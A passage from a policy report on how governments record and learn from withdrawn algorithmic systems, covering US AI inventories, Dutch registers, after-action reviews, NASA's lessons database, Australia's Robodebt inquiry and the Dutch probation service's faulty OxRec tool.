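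DHS was less forthcoming when it updated its inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had retired four uses since January and had deleted a fifth entry without explanation. The deleted entry was AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travellers' queries for airport security staff, in use since December 2024. Anyone reading only the new version would not know that AskTSA had existed.

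One of the four retired uses was the Hurricane Score, which ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had used since February 2019. It rated people ICE monitored outside detention from one to five on how likely they seemed to abscond. Before its retirement, it had one of the fuller entries in the inventory. *AI Use Case Inventory*, a searchable copy of the DHS data, shows that ICE built the model itself, trained it on closed cases, and included sex and age among its inputs. ICE reported that it had tested the model, assessed its impact and trained its users, and that people could not appeal.

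None of these answers shows how often the score was right. In 2024 DHS reviewed the tool and found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared scores with what people had done, and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully with age, gender or country of origin. But a score can be equally accurate for every group and still be too inaccurate to be useful. Another agency would need the overall accuracy figures, which the comparison must have produced, but Hysen's account does not include them.

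When ICE retired the Hurricane Score, FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who studies these inventories, why. She could only guess that it "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". OMB had told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet its safeguards by 3 April 2026, so ICE may have concluded that the tool fell short. It may also have replaced the score with something else. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had introduced only that January. Other institutions could learn a lot from an experiment that ended so quickly, particularly after Amazon's experiment with résumé screening, but outsiders know even less about it than about the Hurricane Score.

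Old entries are harder to use when they lack stable public identifiers. OMB requires a permanent number for each AI use but lets agencies remove the numbers from their public lists, and some agencies do not maintain them. Brookings' researchers therefore had to match entries by agency and name. They matched just over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. Agencies may have renamed, merged or dropped the others.

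Missing details about retired systems also make it harder to deal with the old scores and labels they leave in people's files. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, an analysis of the 2024 list by the research organisation New America, reports that 63% of DHS's entries did not state whether the system used personal information. Most of these were new or retired projects. The answer may not exist yet for a new project, but for a retired one it is the first thing to find out before looking for leftover scores and labels.

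### Registers in the Netherlands and the UK

The Dutch government has a public register of algorithms. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they were using or had used. They listed 433, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the register. The organisations had already terminated 141 of the 433.

The organisations said that 82 of the terminated systems had performed as expected or better, and that they had ended some of them for reasons such as a lack of capacity for further development. A reader who knew only that a system had ended might assume that the technology had failed, but the more useful lesson could be to secure staff and money for the next stage before starting a pilot. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), a set of slides on the same study, lists inadequate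 IT platforms and limited capacity among the obstacles.

The figure of 82 may be unreliable because the organisations judged their own systems, and people may remember an experiment kindly once nobody has to rely on it. For 35% of the systems still in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because they had never set goals. They probably did not measure their abandoned experiments more carefully.

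The audit showed that someone with the power to ask can learn far more than a register contains. It also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which would weaken any register that requires more information about risky systems. The US inventory has the same weakness. In the July 2026 update, DHS reclassified a border agency's identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification, and erased the answers about safeguards that the agency had already filled in.

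In the UK, the Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published transparency records across government in January 2025. Prototypes such as A-cubed and Aigent fell outside the DWP's publication plan. The US rules are better in this respect because OMB requires entries for AI in development and in pilots. An agency with a prototype like Aigent would normally have to list it, and later list it as retired. The entry would still not give a reason, but journalists and other agencies would at least know what to ask about.

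Neither government's approach covers everything that staff try. US agencies can report many everyday uses of commercial software together, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and searching for information. If an office stops using an AI summariser because it makes too many mistakes, the register may have no separate entry for that tool to mark as retired.

### Incident databases

Incident databases avoid one weakness of government registers, in which agencies describe their own systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, most of them news articles, and groups those about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that finds news reports automatically. The AIAAIC Repository relies on volunteers and public sources. Entries in all three can cover private companies, which government registers do not, and can include allegations that the system's owner would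 not have published.

The AIAAIC entries come closest to recording an abandonment because they include a field for the owner's response. Chappidi and Singh searched this field, which also covers public apologies, policy reviews and the dismissal of employees. The field shows what the owner did but not why, so they had to work out the reasons from each entry's summary and linked coverage.

Under 5% of the entries in the repository record an abandonment. Owners may rarely withdraw a system after a controversy, but the share also depends on when volunteers write and update the entries. An entry on Arkansas's home care algorithm written in the month of the first complaint would have missed the withdrawal, which came three years later, unless somebody updated it. The low share is therefore weak evidence about how often criticism succeeds.

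Quiet failures seldom reach these databases. SenTop would probably never have made the news, and neither would a hospital tool that sorted support tickets badly for a few months before its developers abandoned it. When a system fails this way inside a company, usually no register covers it either.

### What a useful record would need

A register entry could support learning without being as detailed as a full investigation. The table below lists the minimum an entry would need, using the earlier invented example of a housing agency whose fraud score turned out to be useless. The middle column compares each item with the 2025 federal form.

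| Item | Does the federal form ask for it? | What the housing agency could write |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identification number | Yes, but the public list may omit it | HB-014 |
| End date, and stage when it ended | No | March 2026, after a year of full use |
| Aim | Yes | Find more fraud than random checks do |
| Result | No | 5% of labelled people had committed fraud, the same as in random checks |
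| Reason for stopping | No | The score was no better than chance, and families complained of false accusations |
| What remains | No | Staff deleted the "high risk" labels from 5,000 files |
| Condition for trying again | No | A new score must beat random checks in a trial |

The result is the most important addition because it lets readers judge the stated reason for themselves. After seeing the comparison with random checks, for example, another agency would ask whether anyone could predict fraud from such data. Agencies should also be able to answer "not measured", which would be embarrassing but would warn others not to treat the withdrawal as evidence that the technology had failed.

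Such a record would be cheap to write. If each one took a member of the project team three hours to write and managers and lawyers another five hours to check, records for the 314 uses that US agencies retired in the 2025 inventory would take about 2,500 hours, or roughly one and a half years of one person's work. At $100 an hour, that is about $250,000, or some $6,000 for each of the 41 agencies. Even if slow legal checks raised the time to 40 hours per record, the total would be under $1.3 million. Keeping the entries permanently would add almost nothing to the cost, since they are rows in a data file.

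These figures leave out the cost of measuring whether a system worked, which could be far higher. But an agency needs that measurement anyway to decide whether to keep the system, and if it has not made one, it can say so in the record.

Getting agencies to fill in the form properly is harder than paying for it. DHS's inventory went from 17 fields in 2023 to 54 in 2024, but more fields do not guarantee more information. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in deployment in 2025 lacked some of the required details about managing risk. A few compulsory questions about each retired system would probably achieve more than another long list. Without checks, agencies could write "changing priorities" in every entry, so auditors could ask for evidence behind a random sample of answers, much as the Dutch auditors went beyond the register by asking organisations directly.

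## After-action reviews

A register entry can explain a withdrawal only if somebody has worked out the reason. The best-known method is the after-action review, a structured discussion in which a team goes over what it intended, what happened, why, and what to change, soon after an event. The US Army developed the method to train soldiers, and it later spread to hospitals, airlines and companies. Experiments show that it helps people who are about to repeat a task, but it is much less certain that it helps an institution that has permanently shut down a system.

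### From umpires to discussion

Before the 1970s, human umpires decided who had won the US Army's mock battles, partly by judging the attacking force's size, speed and noise. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how the senior umpire then lectured the troops on their performance. The troops often resented this feedback, which was largely opinion.

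Army researchers replaced the lecture with a discussion, borrowing from the military historian S. L. A. Marshall. During the Second World War, Marshall interviewed soldiers as a group immediately after a battle, and the Army's historians went on to hold more than 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone.

The researchers also found a way to record who would have been shot. In a system the Army introduced in 1973, soldiers wore numbered helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. A soldier who spotted an opponent fired a blank and reported the opponent's number to a controller, who passed it on so that the opponent counted as a casualty. In early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting without being told to, to work out what had happened.

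The discussions therefore depended on a record that both sides accepted. A team that reviews an AI system without logs or test results is more like the old umpires.

### How a review runs

In an after-action review, a group asks what it set out to do, what actually happened, why, and what it will do next time. Army guidelines give about a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the causes and half to the next attempt (Garvin 2000, *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*). Garvin thought that many groups outside the Army go straight to the causes, then argue endlessly because they have not agreed on the goal or the facts. The Army's goals are precise enough to prevent this, but few AI pilots start with goals as clear. One Army goal is to hit a tank moving at 20 miles per hour, at night and from 2,000 yards, 80% of the time.

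Everyone in a squad or platoon attends its after-action review, but reviews of larger units may include only the leaders and other key people, according to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013). In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force also explains their plan. The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion. A facilitator, preferably someone with little at stake, asks open questions and lets the participants do most of the talking.

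Participants look for what went wrong rather than whom to blame, and if they must refer to someone, they use a role such as "the platoon leader" instead of a name. Garvin reports that personnel evaluations exclude mistakes admitted in a review, and that supervisors cannot use them against soldiers later. This protection does not cover concealment, and one officer told Garvin that hiding a fact had recently been "death to your career". By contrast, many of the software companies that Ewusi-Mensah studied fired or demoted key staff when they cancelled a project.

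Before the review ends, the group decides who is responsible for each change. Leaders then arrange retraining and rewrite any procedure that caused trouble. The U.S. Army devoted one of the four chapters of a new manual to this follow-up, according to its *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025). The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests checking the action plan four to six weeks after a large exercise, because people find it hard to act on good ideas once they are back at base.

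In Garvin's best example, soldiers in the US operation in Haiti in the 1990s searched towns for weapons and initially found few. In their first review, they noticed that residents feared the military police's German shepherds, so they put the dogs at the front in the next town, and cooperation improved. After another review, they put a woman in command of one unit, hoping that local women would help, and cooperation improved again. After a third, they searched house by house instead of confronting people in the street, and collected still more guns. These changes could have worked for other reasons, and frightening people into cooperating is not an admirable lesson, but the soldiers could test each idea quickly.

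Even the Army finds the method difficult. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007), a study of 40 reviews observed at one of its training centres, found that many facilitators, including some of the most skilled, gave too much information and slipped into lecturing. Some relied too heavily on prepared slides. The management writer Peter Senge, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, complains that companies reduce the practice to "a sterile technique".

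### Other kinds of review

Organisations use the names of reviews loosely, but the usual meanings differ in who does the work and what they want to know.

| Review | Who carries it out | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| After-action review | The people who did the work, with a facilitator | What should we do differently next time? |
| Audit | Auditors from outside the team | Did the organisation meet a rule or standard? |
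| Investigation | People with authority to collect evidence | What happened, and who or what was responsible? |
| Project post-mortem | The project team, usually when the project ends | How did the project compare with its plan and budget? |
| Blameless post-mortem | A software team, after an outage or similar fault | What allowed the fault, and how can we prevent another? |

The blameless post-mortem is the closest to the Army's method, but it centres on a written account with a timeline and a list of repairs, usually for a service that is still running. A team that has withdrawn an AI system has nothing left to repair, so it needs the broader scope of a project post-mortem as well as the no-blame rule.

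An organisation may need several kinds of review after a withdrawal, but it should keep them separate. If staff expect the meeting about lessons to influence a disciplinary case, they will prepare a defence. Because an after-action review does not assign blame, it is also unsuitable for deciding whether someone broke the law or who should compensate the victims. Those decisions require an investigation or, in the worst cases, a public inquiry.

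### What experiments have found

Researchers usually test after-action reviews by comparing people who discuss their performance with people who do not. They report the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.79 means people who held reviews scored 7.9 points higher on average.

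*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found that the reviews had a positive effect on average. A 2013 meta-analysis found an effect of 0.67 across 46 samples. Most social scientists would call both effects fairly large, especially since the reviews in the 2013 analysis took only 18 minutes on average.

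Researchers often describe the 2013 result as a 25% improvement in performance, which is easy to misread as 25% fewer mistakes. The figure matches a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 means the average person who held reviews did better than about 75% of those who did not, compared with 50% if reviews had no effect.

The effect may also be somewhat smaller than the headline figures. The 2013 average fell to 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large results. Reviews with a facilitator seemed about three times as effective as reviews without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. However, QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary of Keiser and Arthur's results for child welfare agencies, reports that team reviews work better when the team leads them, while individual reviews work better with an expert. It also reports that reviews are particularly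 effective when people can consult an objective record, such as a video or documents.

A bigger problem for anyone hoping to learn from an abandoned AI system is that researchers in the 2013 analysis typically tested people on the same kind of task soon after the review. Of the 46 samples, 40 came from simulations. Few studies have checked whether the benefit lasts.

*After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the benefits of reviews last. Students in Chile trained on a computer simulation of escaping from a burning office building. After each practice session, one randomly assigned group held a ten-minute review, while the other read unrelated literary passages and answered questions about them. About 12 weeks later, 84 students returned to escape from a simulated burning hotel. Those who had held reviews had lost slightly more of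 their skill, then recovered it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest lasting benefit. An earlier trial with anaesthetists found such a benefit, a 3.5% rise in test scores six to nine months after training.

An abandoned system is a harder test of reviews than either of these. The team will probably never run that system again, and its members may already be working on other projects. Any benefit has to reach different people, perhaps years later, through a document or a rule. The experiments did not measure whether that happens. There is evidence that reviews improve a team, but little evidence about whether they improve an institution that has lost the team.

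A team that holds reviews before a project ends can use what it learns in the rest of the project. An agency could hold reviews after labelling the data, after the first test and after a month of use. These would be much closer to the conditions of the experiments, because the same people would soon apply the lessons. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* summarises a 2005 Harvard Business Review article that recommended such small reviews throughout a project, along with a written statement of the intended results before it starts. The article described a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before, and was horrified to see the team "discovering" the same mistakes again.

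### Lessons in a database

If the people who need a lesson were not at the review, an institution has to store the lesson where they will find it. NASA has tried to do this since 1994 with an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System. NASA's rules require managers to contribute to the database and consult it.

GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) covered 192 managers, who oversaw about 240 programmes and projects. Only 23% had ever entered anything in NASA's lessons learned database, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers said that the database was difficult to sift through and that they were too busy, and GAO also found them reluctant to discuss past mistakes. Most could not name a lesson that had helped their own project, according to GAO's *NASA*.

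A decade later, NASA's Office of Inspector General examined the database again in its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). It surveyed 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had begun between January 2005 and May 2011. Only 57% of the project managers had used the database and 43% had contributed to it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*. The managers thought it was outdated, awkward to use and short of information relevant to their work. It had cost $782,000 to run the previous year, according to the trade publication GCN (2012).

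These figures suggest how easily a lesson gets lost. If the manager of one of these projects learned something useful, there was a 43% chance that they had contributed to the database, and a 57% chance that the manager of another project had ever looked there. Multiplying the two gives about a 25% chance that the lesson was passed on. That estimate is generous, because a manager who contributed once may have left out the lesson that mattered, and one who looked once may have missed it.

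NASA is probably a favourable case, because its engineers repeatedly build similar things and everyone there knows how serious a failure can be. An agency that seldom buys AI systems has even more reason to put each lesson into a form or contract that officials already have to use, and to keep the database as a backup for anyone who wants the details.

Forms and databases do not help an organisation that never looks for lessons, and most companies in the 1995 survey of abandoned software projects never looked.

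### A protocol for shutting a system down

Frimpong proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol to make sure that a withdrawal leaves usable lessons. Each step comes with evidence that an auditor could inspect. The protocol covers systems in areas such as recruitment, credit, fraud detection and public services. Several steps deal with AI debris, the traces that a system leaves in an institution.

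| Step | What the organisation does | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers a withdrawal and authorises it | Signed decision memo |
| 1 | Preserves the system's outputs and the decisions that followed | Decision logs, copies of data |
| 2 | Records the system's purpose and its actual uses | Intended-use statement, list of users |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Incident register, summary of causes |
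| 4 | Checks whether the system altered the organisation's data | History of each dataset |
| 5 | Looks for procedures that still assume the system exists | Comparison of old and new procedures |
| 6 | Assesses whether staff can still do the work themselves | Interviews, training assessment |
| 7 | Assesses lasting distrust and unfairness | Complaints, public feedback |
| 8 | Lets people challenge past decisions | Appeals channel, record of corrections |
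| 9 | Makes someone responsible for the remaining risks | Name of the responsible officer |
| 10 | Carries out the corrections | List of actions and their status |
| 11 | Explains the failure and the changes to the public | Public notice |
| 12 | Stores the lessons and adds them to purchasing and audit rules | After-action review, new contract clauses |

The protocol's best feature is that it preserves the records near the start, because so much else depends on them. Its last step also goes further than NASA's database, since it requires the organisation to change its purchasing and audit rules as well as archive a report.

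The after-action review comes too late, though. An organisation that followed the steps in order might not discuss the lessons until it had finished paying compensation, which could take years, and the developers would have left by then. It would be better to hold the discussion alongside the incident review in step 3 and use step 12 to file the results and change the rules.

Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so its cost and benefits are unknown. Many abandoned AI projects are prototypes that the public never used, and all 13 steps would be excessive for them. Their teams could probably stop after recording the project's purpose, results and reason for ending. Frimpong also expects the protocol to need outside enforcement and some legal protection for candour.

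### Reviewing a withdrawn chatbot

Suppose a benefits agency introduces a chatbot in January to answer claimants' questions in half the country. At the end of June, a charity complains that the chatbot is giving people the wrong appeal deadline. The agency removes it from the website that day but keeps a private working copy and the records of all 40,000 conversations for six weeks.

Before they meet, staff check a random sample of 400 conversations and find that the chatbot gave wrong answers in 48, or 12%. In 30 of those, it gave an old appeal deadline that the agency had changed in April. Staff then load the current guidance into the private copy and ask the same 400 questions again. The 30 deadline errors disappear and no new errors appear, leaving 18 wrong answers, or 4.5%. They also check recordings of 400 phone calls and find that human advisers gave wrong answers in 20, or 5%.

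Ten people attend the review: the project manager, two developers, an engineer from the vendor, two writers of the agency's guidance, two phone advisers, the charity worker who complained, and a facilitator from another department. The charity worker, who saw the system from the other side, has a role similar to that of the opposing commander in an Army review. The group divides its time as the Army does, spending the first half-hour of the two-hour meeting on the goal and the facts.

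The goal had been to reduce phone calls by 20%. Calls fell by 8% in the areas with the chatbot and by 7% in the areas without it, so the chatbot probably made little difference. Nobody had set an acceptable rate of wrong answers.

The group then discusses why claimants got the wrong deadline. The guidance writers had updated the website in April, but nobody had the job of updating the chatbot's copy. Phone advisers noticed the error that month and reported it to a mailbox that the developers did not read. The notes refer to "the guidance team" and "the phone team" and name no individuals.

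The table shows what the agency needed for each finding, and whether it would have lost the evidence by shutting everything down in June.

| Finding | Evidence | Must the agency collect it before shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot barely reduced calls | Phone records from areas with and without it | No |
| It answered 12% of questions wrongly | Random sample of conversations | **Yes**, if the vendor deletes them when the contract ends |
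| Current guidance would have cut errors to 4.5% | Same questions, put to a working copy | **Yes** |
| Human advisers made errors in 5% of calls | Recordings of phone calls | No, but the recordings may expire |
| Nobody set an acceptable error rate | Project documents | No |
| Staff reported the wrong deadline in April | Emails, and the memories of those involved | Emails no, but interviews should come before the team disbands |
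| About 3,000 conversations included the old deadline | Conversations, with contact details where claimants gave them | **Yes** |

Without the findings marked "yes", the agency would have known only that the chatbot had hardly reduced calls and had given some people a wrong deadline. It would probably have concluded that chatbots are too inaccurate for benefits advice. With those findings, it can see that this chatbot was about as accurate as the agency's human advisers when the chatbot had the right guidance, although a sample of 400 is too small to show which was slightly better. The agency may still be right to abandon the chatbot, but for saving few calls rather than for inaccuracy.

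The estimate of 3,000 conversations comes from the 30 cases in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be from 2,000 to 4,000. Staff have to search all the conversations to find the people affected, which is the strongest reason for not deleting them immediately. Privacy is a good reason for not keeping them indefinitely. Once the agency has contacted those claimants, it could keep the 400 sampled conversations with the names removed and delete the rest.

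The checks take little time. If staff need three minutes to check a conversation and six to check a phone call, the original sample, the repeat test and the calls take 80 hours. The meeting adds 20 person-hours, for a total of about two and a half weeks of one person's work.

The group spends the final hour deciding what to do next and assigns each action to a particular post. The head of appeals will write to affected claimants within two weeks and accept their late appeals. The head of the phone service will make sure that reports of wrong advice reach whoever runs the tool. The head of purchasing will add two questions to the form for buying any system that advises the public: who will update its guidance, and what error rate is acceptable.

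The facilitator can check the first two actions after six weeks. The purchasing form is harder to check, because the agency may not buy another chatbot for years. The form should therefore include the reason for the new questions: in 2026 a chatbot gave thousands of people an out-of-date appeal deadline because nobody had the job of updating it.

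## Public inquiries and evaluations of government systems

An after-action review depends on people who are willing to talk, and it cannot decide who broke the law. Outsiders have usually examined the worst failures of government AI systems. In the Netherlands they were judges, members of parliament and inspectors. In Australia it was a royal commission, an independent inquiry that can order people to give evidence and hand over documents. Amsterdam instead tested one of its own systems on real applicants, found the results poor and abandoned it.

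### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, the system for finding welfare overpayments, compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly figure, so the software spread it evenly over the year. The resulting averages were accurate only for people with steady incomes.

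Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. If people with that income qualify for no benefits, the software counts all 13 fortnights of benefits as overpayments. At $500 a fortnight, the person gets a bill for $6,500 that they do not owe.

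The Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2020, including an early trial, and caused severe distress to more than 400,000 people, according to *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025), a statement by the national welfare group ACOSS. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one of the debts unlawful, and the government wound up the scheme the following year. A later government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by a former judge, Catherine Holmes. The commission published its findings in its *Report* in July 2023.

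Holmes found that government lawyers had identified the central problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet nevertheless indicated that the scheme needed no change in the law. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the firm's draft advice finalised.

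Some officials also hid what they knew. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the six people Holmes had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). One had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet submission in 2015, and in 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman's investigation could have exposed the scheme's legal problem two years before the court did.

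The commission's website lists 57 recommendations. The Australian Government counts 56 and accepted all of them, some only in principle. Several turn the findings about legal advice into rules. A proposal to Cabinet must now indicate whether it needs a change in the law. If the Department of Social Services leaves legal advice in draft, it is supposed to finalise the advice or record its reasons within three months. These rules are modest, but Levitt and March would count them as learning because new officials can follow them without having heard of Robodebt.

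### How many recommendations the government carried out

By November 2024, 16 months after the royal commission's report, the Australian Government had fully implemented 28 recommendations, or half, according to its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. Its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists as implemented a recommendation that the government had changed. Holmes wanted Cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether a scheme needed new legislation. The government preferred clear summaries, which it thought would help ministers more than full copies. Ministers probably do read summaries more carefully, but officials who want a scheme approved could leave out of their summary the same warning that ministers missed in 2015.

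Different parts of the government also counted implemented recommendations differently. After a year, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was leading, according to the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. But the government's table for November 2024 marks at least ten recommendations to Services Australia as "ongoing", probably because the agency's 25 included 11 that an independent body was still checking.

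The national audit office, ANAO, has since examined how Services Australia handles the personal information it holds on about 27.5 million people. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the auditors found that the agency had not fully implemented the commission's recommendations on data matching, the comparison of records that Robodebt relied on. It had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols. It had also stopped matching data under a specific law and started following voluntary guidelines instead, without documenting a reason or any legal advice. The agency may have made this change before the inquiry, but it still had not documented the basis for it afterward, even though the inquiry was largely about legal advice.

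The commission's broadest recommendation has also been the slowest to progress. Holmes asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a way to challenge them, plain explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in November 2024, having identified 46 instances of legislation that already authorised automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported that the government announced in July 2026, three years after the commission's report, that it would develop such a framework. The announcement promised further work rather than a law. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to establish a mandatory framework, described in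 her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

Other proposals have stalled. Holmes recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, and saw no reason to treat people who had received benefits differently from other debtors. The government accepted this in principle, but in 2026 *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, a statement by the Australian Greens, an opposition party, listed it among the recommendations that the government had failed to carry out.

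The employment department has also had trouble with the targeted compliance framework, an automated system that penalises people who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the system's most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. It said that it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. The department suspended the penalties, whereas Robodebt's managers continued their scheme through years of criticism. But without the legal framework that Holmes recommended, outsiders have little way to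 check whether the repairs worked.

### Four Dutch systems

Robodebt was one scheme with one very large inquiry. The Netherlands has had a series of smaller examinations, each by a different body.

| System | In use from | What it did | How it ended | Who examined it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014 | Combined government records to list possible fraudsters | A court ruled against it in February 2020 | Judges in The Hague | The government dropped it |
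| Childcare benefits | 2013 | Flagged claims for possible fraud | The tax authority stopped using it in 2019 | A parliamentary inquiry | The cabinet resigned in 2021 and promised compensation |
| Student finance | 2012 | Chose which students to check for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home | The agency stopped using it in 2023, after press reports | Consultants hired by the agency | The cabinet apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination |
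| Probation | 2018 | Estimated the risk of reoffending | The service paused it in February 2026 | The justice inspectorate | The service began a programme of repairs |

The Dutch government's SyRI system looked for people who resembled those already caught committing social security fraud, which risked repeating any bias in the earlier checks. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and several individuals took the state to court. The judges ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life in the European human rights treaty, and criticised the secrecy that made it hard to monitor, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The ruling did not settle whether SyRI worked. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported that it was unclear whether the system had found a single case of fraud in four of the areas that used it.

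The tax authority's algorithm for childcare benefits had used dual nationality as a risk factor, but the student-finance agency's criteria did not mention ethnicity. They included a student's age, type of course and distance from the parental home, which together led to more checks on students with a migration background. Officials who had followed the argument over SyRI might have suspected that neutral-looking criteria could have this effect, but the agency kept using them for three more years.

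### The probation service's swapped formulas

OxRec, a tool from Oxford University, estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years. It uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to place the person in a low, medium or high risk category. Dutch probation officers had to complete it when advising prosecutors and judges, about 43,500 times a year. Their final judgement matched the tool's category in 78% of cases, though nobody can tell how often they would have agreed without seeing it.

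The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the service's algorithms from January to October 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, concluded that the service had never used OxRec correctly. The inspectors read the program code and its version history and found three faults dating from the launch in 2018. OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the software had swapped them, so it rated prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high. It also misclassified people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, although the swap cancelled out this mistake. The third fault was a weight of 0.512 for drug problems in predicting general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571.

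The service had also changed how the tool worked. It left out serious mental illness by treating everyone as if they had none, which made the estimates too low for people who were seriously ill. It removed migration background, because using it would have been unconstitutional, by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for having one. That was the share of people with a migration background among the Swedish prisoners in the developers' data, which covered 2001 to 2009. In the original Swedish study, the reoffender had the higher score in 75% of pairs made up of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The figure was 68% in a Dutch test, and guessing would give 50%.

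To measure the effect of all these flaws, the inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty version and a correct one. The faulty version gave the wrong category for general reoffending in 21% of combinations, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, it gave the wrong category in about 6%. If the error rate were the same in real cases, the service would have put more than 9,000 people a year in the wrong category for general reoffending. But some combinations must be far more common than others, so the true number could be quite different.

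DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The inspectors got that figure by comparing the faulty tool with a correctly installed one, not with who actually reoffended. Even a correctly installed OxRec would misjudge many people. An agency that read only the press coverage could conclude that reoffending tools are 80% accurate, which nobody has shown.

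The inspectorate recommended that the service put someone in charge of its algorithms, test and retrain them regularly, check the code after every change, obey the relevant laws, and report on progress every six months. It also thought it logical to stop using OxRec temporarily if the service could not fix it soon, but did not firmly recommend this because the service warned that a pause would seriously disrupt its work.

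The Dutch probation service paused only OxRec, on 12 February 2026, and kept three other tools that assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, according to the government's reply to the inspectors, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Press reports suggested that the service had stopped using all the tools. The inspectors had found no errors in the software for the three it kept, although two of them had never been tested on a Dutch population. The government intends to bring OxRec back after the repairs. In the meantime, colleagues check one another's advice.

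The government also said that nobody could now tell whether the errors had changed any advice or sentence, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. That is probably true, but the service has collected data on its cases since 2018, so it may still be able to rescore them and find out whose category was wrong. This would be a good first step towards offering those people a review.

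### Did the Dutch government fail to learn?

The probation case became public six years after the SyRI ruling and five years after the cabinet resigned, which might suggest that the Dutch government had learned nothing.

In 2020 a law professor, Gijs van Dijck, argued that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The Dutch probation service replied that its version did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister told parliament that the score selected people by social and economic status. Neither addressed Van Dijck's point that a neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. In 2021 the national human rights institute published rules for risk profiling, which apply to tools like OxRec. The probation service carried out no human rights assessment and did not investigate whether the tool discriminated.

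The service also undermined its own case by arguing that the neighbourhood score changed a person's estimated risk by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, it could have dropped the score with almost no loss of accuracy. Its director, Jessica Westerik, said in 2026 that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but that there had been enough scientific evidence for using neighbourhood and income.

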